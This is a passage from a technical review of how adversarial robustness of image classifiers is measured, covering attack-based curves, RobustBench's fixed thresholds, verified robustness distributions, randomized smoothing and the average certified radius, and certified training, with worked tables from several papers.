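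The comparison over whole curves has two weaknesses. AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes for each network and joined the results with straight lines. The true curve may lie higher or lower between those points, and the AOI values they compare often differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. AutoAttack also isn't part of the pool, so if it breaks an image at a smaller size than every attack in the pool, the frontier doesn't include that result.

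### What a high index leaves open

The attack frontier, like the result of any attack, is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. If the true distances in the four-image example were half of those on the frontier, attack A would still score 83%, and the two attacks together would still score 100%.

Marro and Lombardi found that, on networks small enough for exact verification, the best of seven attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2% to 4% on average. Exact verifiers can't yet check this for the much larger networks on RobustBench.

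An attack can have an AOI close to 100% even when its distances are noticeably larger than the best in the pool. Suppose that every image is correctly classified, the mean distance on the frontier is 0.05, and the largest is 0.20. An attack whose distances are all 10% too large has an area of about 0.055 and an index of (0.20 − 0.055)/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 97%. A single image with a very large distance increases ε_min and pushes every attack's index closer to 100%.

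Scionis and colleagues include only gradient-based attacks in their pool, and they acknowledge that this makes their results unreliable for defenses with gradient masking. For example, one defense in RobustBench had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of that drop. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They now flag a result as possibly unreliable whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

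Scionis and colleagues suggest using the query budgets to save computation. They would reject a new defense if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defense's curve after 12,000, since more queries could only lower the new curve further. But a better attack might also lower the established defense's curve, so the rejection is a sensible way to allocate computation but doesn't prove that the new defense is less robust.

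### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank defenses with a second index. For each image, they take the largest attack distance that any defense in the pool achieved. These distances give the defense frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that does as well on every image as the best defense for that image. A defense's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the defense frontier:

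DOI(f) = A(f) / A_def.

The area under a robustness curve is the mean attack distance. The Defense Optimality Index divides this area by a number that is the same for all defenses, so it ranks them by mean attack distance. Adding a new defense can change every score, but not the order of the existing defenses.

The ranking avoids the choice of a threshold, but like any average it can hide a crossing. Consider two defenses and four images:

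| Image | Defense A | Defense B | Defense frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.065 |

Both defenses have a DOI of 0.05/0.065, or 77%. At a perturbation size of 0.03, A classifies all four images correctly and B classifies two correctly. At 0.07, A misclassifies all four, while B gets two right. A is therefore the better choice if perturbations are expected to be small, and B if they are expected to be large.

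This happened with real defenses too. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ2, with their ranks among 20 defenses.

| Norms used in training | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |
| ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |

The last two networks have almost the same DOI, yet the ℓ∞-trained one leads by 12 points at a size of 0.5. Their curves cross at a larger size. Scionis and colleagues agree that the area can't be used to tell where along the curve a defense is robust, and they recommend that readers also consider which sizes matter for the application.

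They also recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at different thresholds. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places over the range they tested. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places. Some of these moves reflect very small differences in accuracy. At the standard ImageNet threshold, the top two defenses scored 53.9% and 53.8%, a difference of one image in 1,000.

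Reporting a separate DOI for each norm at least shows that the choice of norm matters. The CIFAR-10 defense that ranked first in ℓ∞ came 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. The ℓ1-trained network in the table ranked third in ℓ0, first in ℓ1 and third in ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞. On ImageNet the rankings were more consistent across norms, and three defenses from one research group were in the top four in every norm.

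### The case for a fixed threshold

RobustBench still ranks defenses at a single perturbation size for each norm and dataset, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The ℓ∞ size is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 size for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

One reason to use fixed thresholds is that robustness to large perturbations isn't always desirable. Croce and colleagues use sizes from the literature that should be too small to change an image's correct label. A larger perturbation may change a picture of a cat so much that people would no longer call it a cat, and a classifier that still answers "cat" is then wrong. The area under a curve gives large and small sizes equal weight, and the DOI includes every size up to the largest distance that any defense achieved on any image.

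Risse and colleagues offer a way to judge which perturbation sizes are too large. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, which was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. No classifier can be robust on both images of such a pair to perturbations of half their distance or more, because both images can then be changed into the one midway between them. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 0.135, over four times the usual threshold of 8/255. For the traffic signs it is about 9/255, so the same threshold would be close to the maximum.

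The limit applies only to the closest pair, and most images could tolerate larger perturbations. Still, it makes the crossing between TRADES and PGD training less important, because PGD training leads at 0.15, which is above the limit.

A fixed threshold is also fairer, because it tests the claim that a defense's developers made. Most defenses are trained for a particular norm and perturbation size, and Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for testing them in settings they weren't trained for. But an attacker can use other norms and sizes, so performance there still matters to anyone who wants to use the classifier.

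A shared threshold also makes mistakes easier to correct. RobustBench invites researchers to attack the listed defenses with their own methods, and reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found alongside AutoAttack's. To make AutoAttack more reliable, RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an internal optimization procedure, because these features often make attacks fail without adding much robustness.

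How much a fixed threshold hides depends on the norm. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, every defense's rank by DOI is within two places of its rank by accuracy at 8/255. They found only one pair of defenses, on ImageNet, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the threshold. In ℓ2, by contrast, one defense moves from 14th place to third.

Researchers can report both the accuracy at one threshold and a curve. Once an attack has found a distance for every image, those distances give the accuracy at 8/255 and at every other perturbation size without further computation. Researchers can choose the threshold before the experiment, as RobustBench in effect requires, and then plot the curve up to a limit that suits the data. If the curves don't cross in this range, the choice of threshold within it can't change which classifier is more accurate. If they do cross, the accuracy at a threshold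 chosen after seeing the curves is weak evidence that one classifier is more robust, because another threshold would have favored the other classifier.

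## Curves built from certified distances

Unlike an attack curve, a curve drawn from certified distances can only rise as methods improve. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, computed such curves for 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, then for networks before and after adversarial training.

For each image, they search for the critical ε, the largest perturbation size at which the network provably still classifies the image correctly. This equals the minimal adversarial distance, except for whether the boundary point itself is included. Their search usually stops slightly below the critical ε, so it returns a certified distance. They call the distances for a set of images a robustness distribution. They leave out misclassified images, so their curves start at 100% regardless of the network's accuracy.

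### k-binary search

For MNIST, Bosman and colleagues use a grid of 200 perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. An ordinary binary search, as in the 2017 study, needs each answer before it can choose the next size, but a single query can run for an hour without returning an answer.

Their k-binary search runs k queries at once, at sizes that split the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts. One answer can make another query unnecessary. A proof of robustness at some size also covers every smaller size, and an adversarial example found at some size is also allowed at every larger one. Suppose that k is 2 and the true distance is 0.0364:

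1. The queries start at 0.133 and 0.267. The verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.133, so the program cancels the other query.
2. It tries 0.045 and 0.089, finds an adversarial example at 0.045 and cancels the query at 0.089.
3. It tries 0.015 and 0.031, proves robustness at 0.031 and cancels the query at 0.015.
4. It tries 0.035 and 0.041. There is a proof at 0.035 and an adversarial example at 0.041.
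5. It tries 0.037 and 0.039 and finds an adversarial example at 0.037. The certified distance is 0.035.

On the 12 networks, the search took 163 minutes per image with one query at a time and 112 minutes with two. Processor time rose from 169 to 213 minutes because some of the cancelled work was wasted. Eight parallel queries cut the search time to 74 minutes but used 454 minutes of processor time, and sixteen were slower than eight, probably because each query had less memory. The certified distances were the same regardless of how many queries ran in parallel.

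The grid alone leaves a gap of 0.002 between the certified distance and the upper bound, which is the smallest size with a known adversarial example. Time-outs and memory errors widen this gap. If both queries in step 5 had timed out, the certified distance would still be 0.035, but the upper bound would be 0.041. Queries close to the true distance are the hardest, so the gap often widens on difficult networks. On the 12 ordinary networks, it widened in only 61 of 2,301 searches, or less than 3%.

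### Twelve networks with ordinary training

The 12 networks are fully connected and have between 42,000 and 2.9 million parameters. Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST. The computation took about 8,100 processor hours with k = 2.

The ranking of two of the networks, "net" and "relu_4_1024", depends on the perturbation size. Of the training images each network classifies correctly, net is robust on 100% and relu_4_1024 on 93% at a perturbation size of 0.012. At 0.04, net falls to 49% and relu_4_1024 to 66%. The order at each size is the same if misclassified images count as failures. Net is then robust on 99% of the images and relu_4_1024 on about 86% at 0.012, and at 0.04 the figures are about 49% and 61%. The curves of relu_4_1024 and a third network, net_256x6, cross between 0.06 and 0.08. Both crossings are almost certainly real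 for these images because the gaps between the bounds are so small.

To test whether the same images are hard for different networks, Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by certified distance on each network and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The mean over all pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The correlation tended to be higher between networks with similar architectures. On training images, it was 0.82 for two six-layer networks but only 0.18 for net and relu_4_1024.

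These correlations show that an image's distance depends a good deal on the network. When two undefended networks order the test images this differently, some images' distances will shrink whenever one network replaces another, even without adversarial training. A paired change therefore mixes the effect of the defense with the effect of changing networks.

### What "no significant difference" can hide

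Bosman and colleagues also compared each network's distances on training images with those on test images. They used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. None of the 12 differences was significant at the 5% level. They conclude that the distributions generalize to new images, and that the training images are enough to analyze a network's overall robustness.

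But the test can detect only large differences in samples this small. For n and m images, D has to exceed about

1.358 · √((n + m) / (n · m)).

With 100 images in each group, the threshold is 1.358 · √0.02 ≈ 0.192, so the curves could be 19 percentage points apart at some perturbation size without the difference being significant. The least accurate network, nn, classified only 80 training and 76 test images correctly, which raises the threshold to 22 points. A threshold of 10 points would require about 370 images per group, and one of 5 points about 1,475. Even then, the test would often miss a true gap equal to the threshold, since the measured gap varies from sample to sample.

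The published means suggest that networks may be somewhat less robust on new images. The mean certified distance is lower on test images for ten of the 12 networks and the same for the other two, with an average shortfall of about 7%. However, the 12 results aren't independent, because they all use the same images, and the chosen test images may be a little harder.

### The log-normal fit

The distances of all the networks except net_256x4, 11 of the 12, were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that the shape may be related to the gradients of ordinary networks, which are also close to log-normal. If the fit held in general, a few dozen verified images would be enough to estimate the whole curve.

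This conclusion also rests on a test that failed to find a difference. For one sample of 100 images and a fixed curve, the threshold for detecting a difference is about 14 percentage points. A curve fitted to the same images lies closer to their data than a fixed one, so the usual threshold is too lenient unless it is corrected for the fitting.

For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 400 other training images. The new distributions did not differ significantly from the old ones, and the means changed by at most about 7%. But the test now rejected the log-normal shape. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the data lie on a grid.

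The grid can explain part of it. For relu_9_200, by a rough calculation, about 3% of the images fall in each grid step near the peak, so rounding could add up to three points to D, while the threshold for 400 images is about seven points. More likely, the log-normal curve is a decent approximation and the larger sample exposed its errors.

### Fully connected networks after adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues retrained the two MNIST networks that had the lowest and highest median distance, nn and relu_4_1024. They also trained two fully connected networks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. One-step training used FGSM with a random start, and iterative training used PGD. The perturbation size in training was 8/255 on GTSRB, but on MNIST it was 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD, so the two methods are not directly comparable on MNIST.

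They report the means but show the medians only in box plots, which show that adversarial training raised the medians. The table gives results for test images. "Unresolved" is the share of images with at least one failed query between the two bounds. The last column gives a range for the mean distance over all 100 images, counting misclassified images as zero. The lower end uses the certified distances, and the upper end adds the mean gap.

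| Network | Training | Accuracy | Mean certified distance, correct images | Unresolved | Mean distance, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 | 5% | 0.025 to 0.027 |
| | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.174 | 31% | 0.155 to 0.158 |
| | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 | 35% | 0.206 to 0.209 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 | 19% | 0.068 to 0.071 |
| | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.223 | 36% | 0.223 to 0.226 |
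| | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 31% | 0.223 to 0.226 |
| GTSRB, 6 layers | ordinary | 80.0% | 0.008 | 25% | 0.007 to 0.011 |
| | FGSM | 60.4% | 0.023 | 66% | 0.016 to 0.030 |
| | PGD | 61.3% | 0.027 | 67% | 0.019 to 0.022 |
| GTSRB, 7 layers | ordinary | 79.4% | 0.007 | 63% | 0.006 to 0.015 |
| | FGSM | 58.6% | 0.014 | 76% | 0.009 to 0.028 |
| | PGD | 67.3% | 0.015 | 85% | 0.012 to 0.034 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly lower means for the two ordinary MNIST networks, 0.027 and 0.068.)

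For the two MNIST networks and the six-layer GTSRB network, the ranges after training lie entirely above those before it, which proves that the mean distance increased on these images. For the seven-layer network, the ranges overlap, so the two-bound test is inconclusive even though the mean certified distance doubled.

Part of the proven gain may come from tuning rather than from the attack used in training. Bosman and colleagues tuned the training settings of the new networks, whereas the ordinary MNIST networks came from earlier research. FGSM training raised nn's accuracy by 15 points, which adversarial training alone would not normally do.

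On relu_4_1024, PGD training looks clearly better than FGSM training if one considers only correctly classified images, with a mean of 0.290 against 0.223. Over all images the two networks are tied, because the PGD-trained one misclassifies so many. Their curves have very different shapes, as accuracy under a PGD attack on the test set shows:

| Training of relu_4_1024 | No attack | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
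| ordinary | 93.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 97.8% | 64.7% | 15.4% |
| PGD | 78.2% | 68.0% | 63.2% |

Bosman and colleagues write that adversarial training increased robustness across the entire set of verified inputs, not just for the least robust ones. This describes the distributions of correctly classified images, so it doesn't mean that every image gained. PGD training lowered the accuracy of relu_4_1024 by about 16 percentage points, so at least that share of test images went from a positive distance to zero and dropped out of the distribution.

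Adversarial training also made verification harder. On nn, timed-out queries rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and to 178 with PGD. In the 2017 study, the search finished more often on the adversarially trained network, so adversarial training doesn't consistently make verification harder or easier.

### Convolutional networks and CIFAR-10

For two convolutional MNIST architectures, Bosman and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained. DiffAI is a training method that uses computed bounds instead of attacks.

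| Network | Training | Accuracy | Mean certified distance | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convSmall | ordinary | 98.3% | 0.138 | 0.012 |
| | DiffAI | 97.7% | 0.149 | 0.006 |
| | PGD | 99.0% | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| convMedG | ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.016 |
| | PGD at 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.053 |
| | PGD at 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.036 |

The gain is clear only for convMedG with PGD training at 0.3. Its mean certified distance of 0.288 is twice the upper bound for the ordinary network (0.127 + 0.016 = 0.143), and its accuracy is no lower. With training at 0.1, the change in the mean is between −0.010 and 0.059, so it is unclear whether there is a gain. It is also unclear for DiffAI. For convSmall with PGD training, the lower end of the range for the change is just above zero, but this does not prove a gain because the ordinary network's mean leaves out six images on which every query failed.

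A t-test found significant differences in mean certified distance for all of these networks except the one with DiffAI. However, certified distances are lower bounds, so a difference between them can come from the verifier finding tighter bounds for one network.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier often failed at every size tested. The next table gives test accuracy, followed by the share of correctly classified images for which the verifier gave no answer.

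| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 54.0%; 30% | 36.7%; 51% | 51.0%; 62% |
| conv_big | 65.0%; 22% | 58.8%; 54% | 59.3%; 47% |
| resnet_4b | 74.5%; 19% | 43.9%; 60% | 52.0%; not reported |

The means still rose, for instance from 0.002 to 0.036 for the fully connected network with FGSM training. But the 0.036 comes from only 17 images, and nobody knows how the unsolved images would have changed it, so Bosman and colleagues excluded all the CIFAR-10 networks from their further analysis.

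They also excluded two convolutional GTSRB networks, for which the certified distances were generally zero. When this lower bound is zero, the gap equals the size of the smallest successful perturbation. On one network, the mean gap rose from 0.016 to 0.029 with FGSM and 0.048 with PGD, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.7% and 79.3%, respectively. The larger gap is the same kind of evidence an ordinary attack provides, and it can't prove a gain in robustness.

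A weaker guarantee may help with such networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) reports lower bounds up to 3.31 times as large as those of related methods. The method's results hold with at least 99% confidence, not certainty.

### The robustness margin

Members of the same group have also proposed summarizing a distribution with one number, the robustness margin. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues define it in *Robustness Margin* (2025) as the largest perturbation size at which a correctly classified image stays robust with probability 1 − σ. With σ = 0.05, 5% of the correctly classified images have distances below the margin.

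The margin can be estimated in two ways. The non-parametric estimator sorts the distances and uses the binomial distribution to choose two of them as the ends of a confidence interval. With 100 images and a 95% interval, these are the 2nd and 11th smallest distances. The parametric estimator assumes that the distances are log-normal. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the log distances and places the margin 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, with an interval around it.

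Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both estimators on three ordinary MNIST networks by drawing repeated samples from a large set of certified distances. Reliably identifying which of two networks had the larger margin took about 100 images with the parametric estimator and at least 200 with the non-parametric one. The non-parametric estimator was unreliable below 20 images, because even with 20, the smallest distance lies above the true margin in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of samples, which makes the whole interval too high.

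The log-normal assumption thus halves the number of images needed, at least on these networks. One of the three, net_256x4, had failed the log-normal test, but its estimates still agreed with those from the full data. A moderate misfit may therefore have little effect on the estimates.

Adversarially trained networks, which Kielhöfer and colleagues did not test, are a harder case. Bosman and colleagues list 20 networks with adversarial or DiffAI training. On test images, nine failed the log-normal test (six fully connected networks and three convolutional ones), eight passed, and for three the test was invalid because some distances were zero. Four of the passes were on CIFAR-10, where so few images had certified distances that almost any smooth curve would have passed. All four fully connected MNIST networks, which had the most precise distances, failed.

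If the distances don't follow a log-normal distribution, the estimated margin can be far off. Suppose training moves 90% of the images to a distance of 0.30 and leaves 10% at 0.05. The true 5% margin is 0.05, but the log-normal formula gives about 0.10. Adding images narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error. For a network with adversarial training, it is safer to verify 200 images and not assume a log-normal distribution. The sample also needs a representative mix of classes, since Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions usually differ between MNIST digits.

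The margin requires choosing σ instead of a perturbation size, and the ranking can depend on σ too. At σ = 0.05, net and relu_4_1024 tied, although relu_4_1024 had the highest median of the 12 networks. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to choose, because engineers already work with tolerable failure rates.

But leaving out misclassified images weakens this interpretation. The accuracy of relu_4_1024 is 94.1%, so it misclassifies more than 5% of unperturbed images. If these count as zeros, its margin at σ = 0.05 is zero, while net, with an accuracy of 99.6%, still has a positive margin, so the two are no longer tied.

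Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend verifying more images until the two networks' intervals no longer overlap. This saves computation, but each additional check makes it more likely that the intervals will separate by chance. Fixing the number of images in advance, or using wider intervals for the early checks, would control the error rate.

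## Average certified radius and easy inputs

Complete verifiers can't handle networks large enough for ImageNet, so certificates for such networks give only a lower bound on the distance. The usual method is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to prove that a classifier correctly labels 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images under every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.5.

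### Certifying by vote

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on each copy, and outputs the most common label. The certificate holds for this smoothed classifier, not for the original network.

Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the correct label. A perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible network with this p is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that network, the probability of a correct vote falls to

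Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that ‖δ‖₂ must be less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Papers on smoothing call this certified distance the certified radius. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Since nobody can compute p exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p, with an error rate α of 0.001. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

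The number of votes limits the certified radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because any smaller p would produce a unanimous vote with probability below α. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes, this bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.9, whether the true distance is 2 or 20. Ten times as many votes would increase the maximum radius only to about 2.2.

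*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only 200 votes, which lowers the ceiling on the certified radius to about 1.83σ. For one of its models, the median radius is 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each median equals the ceiling for its noise level, so it depends only on σ and the number of votes.

### Why the average favors easy inputs

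The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) looked at ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with their own models. Seven based the claim on ACR even though their models were not better at every radius.

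Sun and colleagues object that ACR depends mostly on easy inputs, those with p close to 1. The radius grows slowly with p at first and then very fast:

| p | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius divided by σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

Raising an image's p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average certified radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Suppose training raises p from 0.99 to 0.999 for one image and lowers it from 0.70 to 0.45 for another. The mean radius of the two images rises from 1.43σ to 1.55σ, although the second has lost its certificate.

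In an extreme case, a classifier ignores its input and always gives the same label. Its votes are unanimous, so its ACR grows without limit as the number of votes increases. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every input, on a data set with two equally common classes and σ = 1:

| Votes per input | ACR, always the same label | ACR, p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
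| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The classifier with the higher average certified radius changes twice as the number of votes increases, and beyond 200 votes it is always the constant classifier. With 100,000 votes, the constant classifier would average about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the other, despite getting half the inputs wrong. Its certificates are correct, since no perturbation can make a constant classifier misclassify inputs of its own class. Its true mean distance would be infinite, so the averaging causes the problem, not the smoothing.

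Whether ACR gives easy inputs too much weight depends on whether progress is measured in probability or distance. Sun and colleagues calculate that a small gain in the probability p can raise ACR over 1,000 times as much on an easy input as on a hard one. But an attacker has to overcome distance rather than probability, and ACR gives every unit of distance the same weight. A stronger objection is that a larger radius on an image that was already safe can offset the loss of another image's guarantee.

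### Training that ignores hard inputs

To show that one can raise ACR this way, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training, the standard method, which trains the network on images with random noise. They made three changes:

1. Partway through training, they discard every training image with p below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. On CIFAR-10 this removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.0.
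2. They show the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius is larger.
3. Random noise rarely causes an error on an easy image, so they use PGD to look for noise of the same length that does.

The table compares the result with Gaussian training and CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR. The last five columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at different ℓ2 radii.

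| σ | Training | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy inputs | 0.564 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| | Easy inputs | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
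| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 |
| | Easy inputs | 0.844 | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 |

Training on easy inputs gives the highest ACR at every noise level, but its lead over CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 disappears across three runs. On ImageNet, the method achieves 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

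At σ = 0.5, ACR rose by 35% compared with Gaussian training, while the share of images with any certificate fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. At least 9.4% of the test images therefore lost their certificate. Some of them may still be classified correctly, because with ten classes a label can win with less than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a formula that also uses the runner-up's probability can certify such images. If the correct label has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.25, that formula gives a radius of 0.27σ, while the simpler one gives no certificate. Still, many of the images that lost their certificate are probably misclassified, since Sun and colleagues found that the methods with high ACR also leave more images with p close to zero.

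Discarding images accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding and reweighting without the adversarial noise left accuracy at radius zero at 81.1%, almost the same as with Gaussian training, and raised accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 54.6%. Adversarial noise alone lowered accuracy at radius zero to 76.7%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding hard images alone lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

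Earlier methods don't discard images, but they may have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues measured the average size of the training gradient, a rough proxy for an image's influence on the network. The gradient on easy images (here, p above 0.5) was 0.45 times as large as on hard ones for Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as large for CAT-RS.

### The proposed replacements

Sun and colleagues recommend dropping ACR. When the number of votes and the error rate are fixed, they would report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. Someone who needs protection only against small perturbations would choose a small σ anyway. Applied to their CIFAR-10 results, this gives the following percentages:

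| Radius | Gaussian | CAT-RS | Easy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| 1.0 | 23.8 | 38.5 | 38.9 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 20.6 |

By this measure, the method built to exploit ACR outperforms Gaussian training at every radius shown except zero. Much of the loss at small radii came from comparing networks at a noise level that was too high for those radii. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the field has made progress, especially at large radii.

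When the number of votes varies, they would publish the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with many votes. One network is then better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its images have a p above the threshold. At a fixed σ, each p corresponds to one radius, so this amounts to checking whether the certified curves cross. This rule can't rank many pairs of networks. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than the earlier method SmoothMix, but training on easy inputs does worst below p = 0.75 and best only at high p.

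Readers can also use the distribution to calculate certified accuracy for fewer votes without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 votes and an error rate of 0.01 requires a p of about 0.81. The expected certified accuracy is the share of images that reach that value, which is 31.6% with easy-input training.

Sun and colleagues also suggest treating the noise level σ as a variable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimates a suitable σ for each input. It trains the estimator only on inputs that have a positive radius at some noise level, so the estimator too learns nothing from the hardest inputs.

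*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses ACR to estimate how much radius a classifier loses with fewer votes. The objection about trading one input's radius for another's is weaker there, because the network stays the same and fewer votes generally lower the radius of every input.

### Certified training and ease of verification

Even when a certified curve rises at every radius, training may only have tightened the bounds, as pruning mostly did in Tjeng and colleagues' experiment, and the network may be no more robust than before.

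This is a particular concern with certified training, which is designed to make networks easier to verify. It minimizes an upper bound on the loss, often obtained by interval bound propagation, which uses interval arithmetic to compute a range of possible values for every unit, layer by layer. The bound is calculated from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. Training on this bound favors weights that keep the ranges narrow, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. Recent methods therefore minimize a weighted sum of this bound and the loss on attacked inputs, which adversarial training uses.

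The result can also depend on whether the verifier matches the training method. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1. One was trained with the Wong–Kolter loss, which uses a linear relaxation, and the other with a penalty based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter but much slower relaxation.

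| Training | Certified, linear verifier | Certified, semidefinite verifier | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite penalty | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Wong–Kolter loss | 82% | 88% | 88% |

The linear verifier makes the second network look almost twice as robust as the first. The semidefinite verifier and PGD together put the first network's robust accuracy between 88% and 90% and the second's at 88%, so the first is at least as robust. The semidefinite verifier is tighter, but it took about five and a half hours per image. Maleki and colleagues used it only on images that the linear verifier couldn't certify, which cut the average to about one hour for the second network.

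*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares adversarial and certified training directly. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network with adversarial training. A "student" with the same architecture then learns to give perturbed images the same output probabilities that the teacher gives the original images, while also minimizing the interval loss. The certified results come from α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

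| Data and ℓ∞ size | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
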